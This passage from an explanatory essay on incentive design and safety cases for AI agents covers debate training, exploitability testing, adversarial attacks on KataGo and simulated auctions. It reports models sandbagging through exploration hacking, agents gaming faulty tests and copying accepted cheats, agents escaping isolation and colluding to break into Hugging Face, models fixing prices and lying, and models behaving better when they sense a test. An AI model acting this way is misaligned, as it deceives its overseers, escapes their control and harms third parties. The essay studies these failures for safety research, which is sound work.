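- **Training can find the global equilibrium in a realistic time.** Algorithms can quickly solve leader-follower games that are small enough to write out as a table. Debate between language models is not such a game, so this is only weak evidence. A model may also know things by intuition that would take an enormous argument to justify step by step.
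- **Exploration hacking is the main thing that could stop it.** The researchers call this "mostly a hunch" and offer no evidence for it. They have no good evidence that training won't simply get stuck, as it does with Bob. They set aside the possibility that the agent manipulates its own training in subtler ways, on the assumption that it is not extremely superhuman.
- **The models are not exploration hacking.** Nobody yet knows how to show this reliably.

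In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids behaviour that would earn a high reward, so that training does not reinforce that behaviour. For example, Bob might already know how to check algebra but choose not to. His reward curve would look the same as if he had never learned how.

An agent that misses the intended outcome may not be avoiding it deliberately. Learning agents often settle on the wrong outcome by accident, as they do in the climbing game. A developer who ruled out deliberate avoidance would still have to rule out these ordinary learning failures.

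Evidence that the models are not missing large rewards from strategies they haven't tried could in principle address both problems. Buhl and colleagues call this an exploration guarantee. A developer might train another model to predict what further exploration would earn, or take many attempts from a trusted model and see how much better the best one does. Studying the model's internal workings might also reveal why training has levelled off.

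They also suggest freezing Alice's policy and continuing to train Bob against it. If her reward hardly falls, they would count this as evidence that she was not exploration hacking. The test seems to provide better evidence about Bob. A large fall would show that he had been missing good attacks, but a small fall might mean only that he was still avoiding them.

One advantage of this approach is that a developer only has to estimate how much more reward a model could gain, not decide whether it is scheming, which is hard to define. But finding that reward is useful only if the reward scheme is sound. For example, without word limits, DeepMind's Bob found more reward and Alice's accuracy collapsed.

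Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before relying on it. DeepMind's later experiment did not test for exploration hacking.

### Why mistakes must be cheap and retraining frequent

Even at equilibrium, the agent will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can predict which mistakes the judge will miss. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that each undetected mistake is as harmful as the agent can make it. The argument can succeed only in a low-stakes setting, where a small number of actions cannot do serious damage.

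It also requires training to continue while the agent is in use, because an agent may behave differently when it meets new kinds of task, or may have behaved well during training only to avoid being changed. In the sketch, the company submits each of the agent's actions to debate and periodically retrains the agent on the results. If the agent began to misbehave in ways the judge could detect, it would lose reward, and retraining would push it back toward good behavior.

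Apart from constant factors, the total harm is then at most

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε*T*,

where ρ is the most harm one action can do, *k* is the number of actions between updates, *T* is the total number of actions, and ε is the share of actions that are wrong at equilibrium. The first term covers the harm done while training catches up with a change, and the second covers the mistakes that remain. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, each of which can do at most £100 of damage, and 1% are wrong at equilibrium. If every action were as harmful as possible, the damage would be £100 million.

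| Actions between updates | Harm while training catches up | Harm from remaining mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £0.5 million | £1 million | £1.5 million |
| 50 | £5 million | £1 million | £6 million |
| 500 | £50 million | £1 million | £51 million |

A company that retrains its agent every 500 actions would gain little from making it more accurate, since cutting the error rate to 0.1% would lower the total only to £50.1 million. The formula is also of little use over short periods. With updates every 50 actions, it gives no protection during the first 2,500 actions, because 50 × √2,500 is 2,500. If a single action could do £1 billion of damage, even the shortest delay in the table would be far too long.

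Buhl and colleagues doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems could ever meet this condition. They hope that earlier systems could, and that developers could use them to research how to make later ones safe.

The developer also needs to know whether one mistake makes another more likely, because the average number of mistakes may not show how they are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a session, 1% of them are bad, and sabotaging a paper takes 60 bad actions. The average is then 20 bad actions per session. If they are independent of one another, the chance of 60 in one session is less than one in a billion. But the average would also be 20 if a third of sessions contained 60 bad actions and the rest none. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop bad actions accumulating across sessions, although Buhl and colleagues accept that copies of one system might coordinate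 anyway.

### When one agent's cheating leads others to cheat

There is now experimental evidence that it can. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on released models. The agents' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed, so the agents did not learn in the usual sense. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

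Of the agents who worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A developer who estimated the error rate from agents working alone would have underestimated it by a factor of about 13 for agents who saw an accepted cheat, and the errors would have come in clusters.

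Telling agents how the system accepted work also had a large effect on cheating. Of 68 agents who read a sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated without having seen another agent do so. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

Catching the cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. Among warned agents, 20% copied a cheat that had no label, while 82% copied one marked as accepted.

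Cheating did not always last or spread. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, which gives some support for resetting the agent between sessions. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of cheats on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but on a second problem every agent followed the rule.

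Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, so the experiments establish that acceptance makes copying more likely. The reason is less certain. Agents may take acceptance as permission, or the record may show them a way past a test that honest work always fails. The second possibility would explain why agents also copied rejected cheats. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming problems with a faulty test, and relied mainly on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

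If a system kept learning, a check that accepted the cheat would normally also reward it, so further training would reinforce the behaviour that the sketch relies on training to correct.

### Behaviour carried over from training with other agents

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved the same kind of influence between agents. During internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

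OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four behaviours that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. For example, when one agent paused because an action seemed unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and gave it a deadline.

OpenAI's evidence about the origin of this behaviour is partly measured and partly inferred. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. During the run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training in which models delegate work to subagents and benefit from cooperating with them. Anderson's *Lessons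 from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI also believes this training played an important part in making agents defer to one another.

This is plausible. In training, a subagent's goals come from an agent working on the same task, so the subagent does well by accepting them. In the incident, agents accepted goals from one another even though they had separate tasks. But training similar models with and without subagents could isolate the cause in a way that reviewing past training cannot. Other causes were also present. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

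An analysis of the actual rewards would not have predicted how long the agents continued. Most had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. It did not, so the extra effort earned them nothing. Agents act on their beliefs about their rewards, and an equilibrium calculation usually assumes that these beliefs are correct.

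Anthropic has reported a clearer link between training and behaviour in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation built by the testing company Andon Labs. In it, models run competing vending-machine businesses and can message one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds in its vending tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in the review *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* (2026), Opus 4.7 had been trained in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed" to dishonesty and dropped the training for Opus 4.8.

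Andon Labs then found no lying by Opus 4.8. The model still fixed prices, though less often, and it negotiated worse. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and accepted prices about twice as high. The removed training had apparently taught the model to resist exploitation as well as to exploit others, so removing it weakened both behaviors.

This is stronger evidence of a cause than OpenAI has, because Anthropic removed the suspected training and the lying stopped. But the two models may differ in other ways, and the behaviour later returned. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 again deceived suppliers, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes and joined price-fixing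 schemes, then broke 11 of its truces. These results alone don't show whether similar training was responsible.

Behaviour in a simulated market is also uncertain evidence of behaviour in a real one. Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation, and a model that treats lying as part of a game, as people do in the board game Diplomacy, may be honest elsewhere. On the other hand, when Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment rather than on ethical grounds. If so, its good behaviour could depend on how likely punishment seems.

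### Is equilibrium the right standard?

These cases also give a reason to doubt that a developer should aim for equilibrium. Learners in classical game theory respond only to their rewards. A pretrained language model also starts with habits from human writing and earlier training, and a modest amount of further training may leave most of these habits unchanged. Its behaviour could then depend more on them than on the equilibrium of the game its developer designed.

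Missing the equilibrium can be desirable. In the prisoner's dilemma, two models that cooperate out of habit earn 3 each, whereas they would earn 1 each at the equilibrium. Claude Opus 5.5 gave up the chance to have its work accepted when it reported the faulty tests. An agent that ignores a reward for bad behaviour is safer than one that has found its best response to that reward.

This objection is sound, but the bounds on wrong answers in debate hold only near equilibrium. A developer who relies on habits therefore cannot use those bounds and has to show instead that the habits will last, which is difficult if training continues. Suppose the two cooperating models each defect in 1% of rounds. Against such a partner, cooperating earns 2.97 on average and defecting earns 4.96, so training on each model's own reward will make defection more common until both earn 1. Similarly, Bob's early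 habit of conceding to Alice had largely disappeared by the end of DeepMind's training.

The developer could stop training to preserve the good habits, but would then lose the protection that retraining provides in the safety case sketch. Alternatively, the developer could change the rewards so that agents earn the most by keeping those habits. The habits would then be part of an equilibrium, and the argument from incentives would apply again.

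Developers don't have to rely on incentives alone. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining their argument with others, such as tests that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave, experiments on models deliberately trained to have a flaw, and studies of a model's internal workings. Several imperfect arguments can together make a reasonable case. If one has a 20% chance of being wrong and another has a 10% chance, the chance that both are wrong is only 2%, provided they fail independently.

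Good test results and debate training may not provide independent arguments that a model is safe. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could easily tell many of its simulated tests from real use. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, its misbehaviour increased moderately. A model that behaves well because it expects someone to judge it could pass such tests and also do well in debate training, so both arguments would fail for the same reason.

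Safeguards outside the model are less likely to share that weakness. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran its automatic review system on records of the agents' actions and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. Such a system can block an action whether or not training has reached an equilibrium, but the developer must still show that the agents cannot evade it.

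## Testing trained agents by searching for profitable deviations

Any safety argument that depends on equilibrium includes the claim that no agent could earn much more by changing its own policy. A developer can test this claim by freezing all the agents but one, training that one, here called the challenger, to earn as much as it can against the others, and recording how much its reward rises. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that freezing the other agents turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem, which standard reinforcement learning can handle, because the other agents' policies stay fixed while the challenger learns.

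### Exploitability

Adding up the largest possible gains gives the agents' exploitability:

exploitability = Σ*ᵢ* (*best-response payoffᵢ* − *current payoffᵢ*).

The sum is over all agents *i*. Exploitability is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. If it is 0.5, no agent can gain more than 0.5 by changing only its own policy. For the stag hunt, the calculation is as follows.

| Policies | First hunter: current, best | Second hunter: current, best | Exploitability |
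|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0 |
| Both hunt hare | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0 |
| First hunts stag, second hunts hare | 0, 3 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| Each hunts stag 60% of the time | 2.64, 3 | 2.64, 3 | 0.72 |

In the last row, hunting stag earns 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average and hunting hare earns 3, so a hunter who mixes them earns 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.64. Either hunter could gain 0.36 by always hunting hare.

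Published figures need some care because Timbers and colleagues call this sum NashConv and define exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of agents, which would make the last row 0.36. The right measure also depends on what the developer claims. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, Garrido-Merchán recommends measuring the largest regret of any agent rather than the sum.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

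The gain a challenger finds is a lower bound on the largest gain available, because a trained policy can't earn more than the true best response. Finding a gain therefore proves that a profitable deviation exists, but a challenger that finds none may simply have learned badly.

To check how much their search missed, Timbers and colleagues ran it on simple poker policies whose weaknesses they could calculate exactly. The challenger found 99% of the possible gain against a player that acted at random, but only 69% against one that always called. An older search method built around poker-specific rules found 65% against the random player. It found 99% against the player that always called, because it assumes that its opponent will do so. Different searches miss different weaknesses, so a developer should run several and report the largest gain.

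The same method failed more seriously in chess. The target was a program trained in the style of AlphaZero, which learns by self-play and looks ahead before each move. The challenger beat an early version but learned nothing useful against later ones. Those versions were beatable, since even the fully trained program could not beat the standard chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the challenger never won a game by chance, so it had no successes to learn from. A developer who saw only the failed search might have concluded that the program had no weaknesses.

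A test report is more useful if it says how hard a weakness was to find as well as how large it is. A chess program that loses to one obscure line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. But a challenger needs far more training to learn to beat the first. In small games, an exact calculation is better than either kind of search. For one simplified poker game, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds and training a challenger took 150 seconds.

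*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes an approach, presented in 2025, that takes less compute. It searches for varied situations in which an agent plays badly, rather than training a challenger. This can reveal weaknesses that a single challenger would miss. However, such a situation offers a profitable deviation only if an opponent can bring it about.

### What cross-play adds to a reward curve

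A reward curve from training measures how well an agent does against its current partners, which is little evidence of how it would do against others. For example, Timbers and colleagues trained a poker agent with a standard reinforcement learning method and matched it against a policy very close to equilibrium. The agent's exploitability, meaning the amount a best response would win from it, was slightly higher than that of a player acting at random, yet it lost only 30% of that amount to the near-equilibrium policy. An equilibrium policy limits its own losses but does not search for an opponent's mistakes, so even a strong opponent can leave most of them unexploited.

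Cross-play gives more information by pairing agents that did not train together. One form pairs different versions from the same run. The table shows three hypothetical runs in which every version wins 50% of its games against a copy of itself, so all three would have the same flat training curve.

| Match | Steady improvement | Cycling | No further change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 against version 1 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
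| Version 3 against version 2 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Version 3 against version 1 | 85% | 30% | 50% |

Only the last match distinguishes improvement from cycling, so a developer has to compare versions far apart in training. DeepMind's check of its debaters paired versions up to 5% of a run apart, so it could detect continuing change but might not have distinguished a slow cycle from progress. Even the results in the third column do not demonstrate equilibrium, because all three versions may share a weakness that none of them has learned to exploit.

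The other form of cross-play pairs agents from independent training runs, which tests whether an agent that works well with its own partner also works with a new one. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same side, left or right, and 0 otherwise. Ten pairs train separately; five settle on left and five on right. Every pair earns 1 and has zero exploitability. But an agent paired with a partner from a randomly chosen other run earns only 4/9 on average, because four of the other nine runs settled on the same side.

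Agents can score well in cross-play without having learned the intended convention. If all ten runs of a stag hunt end with both hunters choosing hare, any two hunters from different runs will also choose hare and earn 3 each. Cross-play is a stricter check in a two-player zero-sum game, because every pairing of equilibrium policies gives the same average payoffs. If agents from different runs do noticeably better or worse than that against each other, at least one of them is not playing an equilibrium policy.

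### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best-known experiments with trained challengers involve KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture the opponent's stones. KataGo learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that the world's strongest professional received a two-stone head start and a time advantage in a match that year to make it roughly even.

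Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained challengers to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. A challenger could use the KataGo network's output for any position, but had no access to its weights. To avoid the problem that stopped the chess challenger, they began training against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the challenger started to win. They then increased KataGo's search, measured in visits, roughly the number of continuations it examines before each move.

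The first challenger won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the challenger was ahead under computer Go's scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule, after which the challenger lost all 1,000 games. A second challenger, trained against the corrected program, found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

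The second challenger won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, when each move can take over an hour, the challenger still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet amateurs could beat it, which is strong evidence that it had found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than become better at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online.

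### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. Soon the original challenger won almost no games. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version of KataGo, it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, they alternated nine rounds of training a challenger with nine rounds of training KataGo to resist it. In another, they used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's original type of network, in case that design caused the weakness. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of these experiments, adds a result for the December 2023 network at a higher search setting. The table shows how newly trained or retrained challengers did with the ring strategy.

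| Version of KataGo | Challenger's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 97% | 4,096 |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023, with more such training | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same December 2023 network | 27% | 65,536 |
| May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
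| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The table shows that none of the defences removed the weakness, but it can't be used to rank them because the challengers trained for different lengths of time. Another challenger found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network, which gave away two stones for no good reason. This challenger beat the network in 91% of games at 512 visits.

The nine rounds also show that cross-play results can suggest steady progress on both sides while the latest agent remains exploitable. With enough search, each new version of KataGo typically beat all the earlier challengers, and the challengers could beat the earlier versions. Yet a challenger trained separately, with less than 5% of the computation used for the final version, beat that version in 81% of games at 512 visits.

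Some of the earlier versions had also looked safer than they were. The challengers trained against versions 5, 6 and 8 did relatively poorly, but the final challenger beat every version, even when the versions searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier challengers had got stuck during training. The chess experiment had the same ambiguity, but here the final challenger's wins resolved it.

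Retraining did increase the computation needed for attacks. The separately trained challenger won only 4% of games when the final version of KataGo used 4,096 visits, and training the challenger further did not help. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so a developer who budgets mainly for fixing weaknesses may run out of resources for finding them.

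These results matter beyond Go because self-play is supposed to expose weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo explored too little because it played only against an identical opponent, and so got stuck with a poor way of judging rings. They suggest training against a wider population of strategies. Another option is to train agents to minimize exploitability, as *ApproxED* (2023) does in small games using learned best responses. A developer who trains agents this way still needs new challengers for the final test, since the agents will have adapted to the old ones.

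The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site lists stronger networks released up to April 2026 but warns that their ratings may be slightly inflated because they play only one another. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that KataGo has since adopted a transformer design too. Higher ratings do not show that these networks resist new challengers, and the earlier transformer's losses give reason to doubt it. In August 2026 the professional player Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could still beat the strongest Go programs by playing chaotically, as if they did not know the game, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is much weaker evidence than a controlled test.

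### Building a game from simulations

Testing one agent at a time shows whether the current policies are stable, but not where the agents might go if they are not. Empirical game-theoretic analysis addresses this by building a small game whose "actions" are complete policies. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) used it to study whether participants in a computer network have reason to follow a routing protocol. The method has five steps:

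1. Choose a few policies for each agent, such as the intended policy and the most obvious ways to depart from it.
2. Run every combination of policies many times and record each agent's average payoff in a table.
3. Solve the table for an equilibrium, which may mix several policies.
4. Train a challenger against that equilibrium.
5. If the challenger gains, add its policy to the table, simulate the new combinations and solve again.

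The analysis can stop when new challengers no longer find a worthwhile gain. Policy-space response oracles, a method for training populations of agents, automates this loop.

Suppose two agents do a job together and divide the fee according to how much each seems to have contributed. The developer starts with two policies, working carefully and skimming. The table shows the row agent's average payoff for these two policies and a third that a challenger discovers later.

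| | Partner is careful | Partner skims | Partner pads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Skim | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Pad the work with filler | 7 | 5 | 2 |

With only the first two policies, careful work is best whatever the partner does, so the scheme looks sound. A challenger trained against a careful partner then learns to pad its work and earns 7 instead of 6. Once the developer adds padding to the table, both agents working carefully is no longer an equilibrium. In one of the new equilibria, each agent pads half the time. Careful work and padding then both earn 4.5 on average, and skimming earns 3. In two others, one agent always pads and the other always works carefully. The developer has to choose which equilibrium to train the next challenger against, and the choice may affect which policy the challenger learns.

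### Errors in the table

Each cell is an average over a limited number of runs. If payoffs vary with a standard deviation of 5, then 100 runs per cell give a standard error of 0.5, and the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 0.7. The gain of 1 from padding could then easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.1 would take 5,000 runs per cell.

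Limiting the error in each cell also limits how much an agent can gain by switching policies. If every estimate is within 0.2 of the true value, an agent at an equilibrium of the estimated table can actually gain at most 0.4 by switching to another policy in the table. This is because the estimate of its current payoff may be 0.2 too high and the estimate for the alternative 0.2 too low. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) tightens such limits by using information about the order of moves in the game.

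Choosing the best of many challengers also tends to overstate the gain from deviating. Suppose 20 challengers have no real advantage and the standard error of each measured gain is 0.5. The largest measured gain will be about 0.9 on average. The developer can correct for this by testing the winning challenger again on new runs.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) explains that the size of the table is the product of the number of policies each agent has. With five policies each, two agents have 25 combinations and eight agents have 390,625. If the eight agents are interchangeable, only the number using each policy matters, which reduces the total to 495.

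Running more simulations cannot correct for a missing policy. Before the challenger discovered padding, a million runs per cell would only have made the developer more confident that careful work was an equilibrium. *A Hybrid Simulation-based Duopoly Game Framework for Analysis of Supply Chain* (2020) includes a check of the solution against the full set of strategies in its method. For neural networks, this check usually means training another challenger, so the result is again only a lower bound.

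### Collusion and better equilibria

Exploitability measures what each agent can gain by changing its own behavior while the others keep theirs, so it can be zero even when two agents would gain by colluding. Suppose a worker and a reviewer each earn 2 when the work is honest and the review is careful. If only the worker cheats, the reviewer catches it and the worker earns 0. If only the reviewer stops checking, it misses honest mistakes and earns 1. Exploitability is therefore zero, but if the worker cheats and the reviewer approves the result without checking, each earns 3.

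A developer can look for such deviations by training groups of agents together while the rest stay frozen. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, so testing every group soon becomes impractical. The search can also fail, as in the climbing game, if the worker and reviewer explore separately, because the worker's first attempts to cheat will meet a careful reviewer and earn nothing. A single program that controls both agents is more likely to find the collusive policy. The agents' combined gain from that policy matters only if both benefit or one can compensate the other.

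Sometimes the designer wants the joint change. Two hunters who both hunt hare have zero exploitability, even though each would earn 1 more if both switched to stag. Garrido-Merchán recommends comparing a team's reward with what a central planner could achieve by choosing everyone's actions. In the climbing game, this comparison would show that agents earning 7 could have earned 11. On large tasks, nobody may know the best possible result, but a planner that does better than the team still shows that the team could improve.

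### Behaviour outside the test

A profitable deviation found in a test may depend on details that differ once the agent is in use. Timbers and colleagues also beat a Go program of their own, but their challenger won by exploiting the way computer Go counts stones at the end of a game. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win. A test can also miss a profitable deviation if the simulator leaves out an action that would be profitable in the real system.

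An agent that keeps learning or remembers earlier encounters may also respond to a challenger differently from its frozen copy. If a language model recognises the test, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did, the measured exploitability applies only to the policy it follows when it expects to be evaluated. The challenger can search only among actions that the test environment permits, but agents may act outside that environment, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of theirs in July 2026.

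## Trying a reward scheme on learning agents and correcting it

A challenger tests one set of trained agents. Training again under the same rewards may produce agents that behave differently, so a developer who wants to rely on the reward scheme also has to train agents under it many times and count how often they reach the intended outcome. If they miss it too often, the developer can revise the rewards or add further ones to guide the agents' learning.

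### What to vary between runs

The runs should cover whatever could differ when the scheme is in use, including the learning algorithm, the agents' starting behaviour, how much they explore and how many of them there are. In the stag hunt, thirty runs with simple learners who begin by choosing stag 80% of the time would all succeed, but they would not reveal that learners who begin at 50% end up choosing hare.

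The number of agents can matter just as much. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, but a group catches a stag only if every member hunts it. Hunting stag is then worthwhile only if the chance that all the others hunt it is above 3/4. The last column below assumes that hunters choose stag unless they are exploring, in which case they pick either action with equal probability.

| Hunters | How often each of the others must hunt stag | Most exploration that joint stag can survive |
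|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% of rounds |
| 5 | 93% | 14% of rounds |
| 10 | 97% | 6% of rounds |

These conditions also interact. Two hunters can cope with starting with an 80% chance of hunting stag, or with exploring at random in a fifth of rounds, but not with both. Each would then hunt stag in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74% of rounds, just below the 75% that the other needs. A developer who changed one condition at a time would miss this failure.

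### How many runs are enough

If a scheme fails in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With a 10% failure rate and 30 runs, that chance is about 4%. Thirty runs without a failure are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is not much above 10%, but they are too few to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 0.1%. The highest failure rate compatible with *n* runs without a failure, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

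| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 30 runs raises the limit to about 15%. The limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If a developer divides 30 runs equally among three learning algorithms and all succeed, the failure rate for any one algorithm could still be as high as 26%.

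Training runs count separately only if they are independent. Ten thousand games between the same two trained agents measure that pair's behavior precisely but count as only one run of the scheme. Thirty fine-tuning runs from one pretrained language model show how that model responds to the rewards, but another model may respond differently.

### Simulated bidders for a spectrum auction

Governments sell radio licences in auctions that can raise billions of dollars, and they often change the rules between auctions. In *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024) trained simulated bidders under both versions of a rule to find out what changing it would do.

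The study examined clock auctions, in which the auctioneer announces prices, bidders state how many licences they want, and the price of any licence type with more demand than supply rises before the next round. To avoid unsold licences, the auctioneer refuses any reduction that would bring demand below supply. The study compared two ways of handling requests from two bidders to drop licences at the same time. Canada's auctioneer put the bidders in random order and processed each one's whole request in turn. The alternative was to put the individual licences in random order.

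In the simulation, two bidders each held bids on three of four inferior licences, and both might want to drop two of these bids to bid on a single better licence. The auctioneer could accept only two of the four reductions. If it processed the reductions bidder by bidder, one bidder switched and the other kept its original bids. If it processed them licence by licence, two times out of three each bidder dropped only one bid, which did not free enough of its bidding allowance to switch.

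d'Eon and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on 25 sets of bidder valuations under both rules, with ten random seeds each, making 1,000 runs. They then calculated how much the bidders could gain by deviating. In 904 runs this was zero, and they discarded 24 runs in which it was above 0.1. When bidders were sufficiently uncertain about each other's valuations, the licence-by-licence rule could lead to longer auctions with more revenue but less total benefit. Bidders learned never to risk switching at the same time, so they often stayed in the auction longer and pushed up prices.

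The ranking reversed, with more revenue under the bidder-by-bidder rule, when simulated bidders simply asked for the most profitable licences at current prices. It also reversed with learning bidders in a larger auction that had three bidders, an extra licence and faster price rises. Because these three features changed together, the experiment can't show which one caused the reversal. PPO, a widely used algorithm and one of the two tested, mostly failed to find an equilibrium in the larger auction, although it had reliably found one in the smaller auction.

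Small modelling choices can have similar effects. When d'Eon and colleagues limited the number of rounds, weak bidders learned to threaten to keep bidding until the limit, which forced stronger ones to give up a licence. The random seed also mattered, and the researchers say that examining only one equilibrium per auction would have led them to very different conclusions.

They advise against treating the most frequent equilibrium as the most plausible, because the choice of algorithm affects which equilibria appear. That is sensible for a government whose real bidders will be companies, but a developer who will train the deployed agents with the same algorithm needs to know how often it reaches each outcome.

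### Adding strategic agents one at a time

A developer can also test a scheme by having some agents follow the rules while others learn to profit by breaking them. *SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) did this for blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain without a central authority. In Bitcoin, participants called miners add blocks of transactions and earn a reward for each block that the network accepts. Researchers already knew that a miner could earn more than its fair share by delaying the publication of its blocks, a strategy called selfish mining.

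SquirRL trains neural networks to find such strategies in three stages. In the first stage, a single strategic agent faces honest participants. This is the worst case for a given amount of computing power, since one agent can carry out any plan that several smaller ones could. The second stage adds another strategic agent to test whether the first agent's strategy survives competition. The third stage has three or more strategic agents.

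The method first recovered the best known selfish-mining strategy, which was a useful check on the search. With several strategic agents, that strategy was no longer an equilibrium, and with at least three, no form of selfish mining appeared profitable. A scheme with a serious worst-case weakness may therefore be harder to exploit when many agents try. Hou and colleagues stress that their results suggest this but do not prove it.

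They also found a weakness caused by combining two reward schemes. Earlier work had proved that honest voting was an equilibrium of a proposed mechanism for finalising blocks on Ethereum, another blockchain. In a simplified version, a voter who colluded with a selfish miner could increase their rewards by up to 30%. The proof was correct for the voting scheme alone but did not cover its use alongside mining rewards. A developer who adds a bonus for checking to an existing reward for finishing work faces the same risk and has to test the two rewards together.

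As with any challenger, a failed search proves little, and the simulator can also be wrong. Hou and colleagues found that a standard worst-case assumption from cryptography about how quickly an attacker can react to others produced physically impossible results with several strategic agents.

### Telling language models about new rules

Training language models hundreds of times is expensive. A cheaper first test is to describe a mechanism to existing models and see what they choose. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 scenarios about AI risks, such as arms races and medical errors, each with the payoff structure of one of six simple games. They tested 15 models, most from 2025. Two copies of the same model achieved the best total outcome in 61% of all scenarios and 57% of stag hunts.

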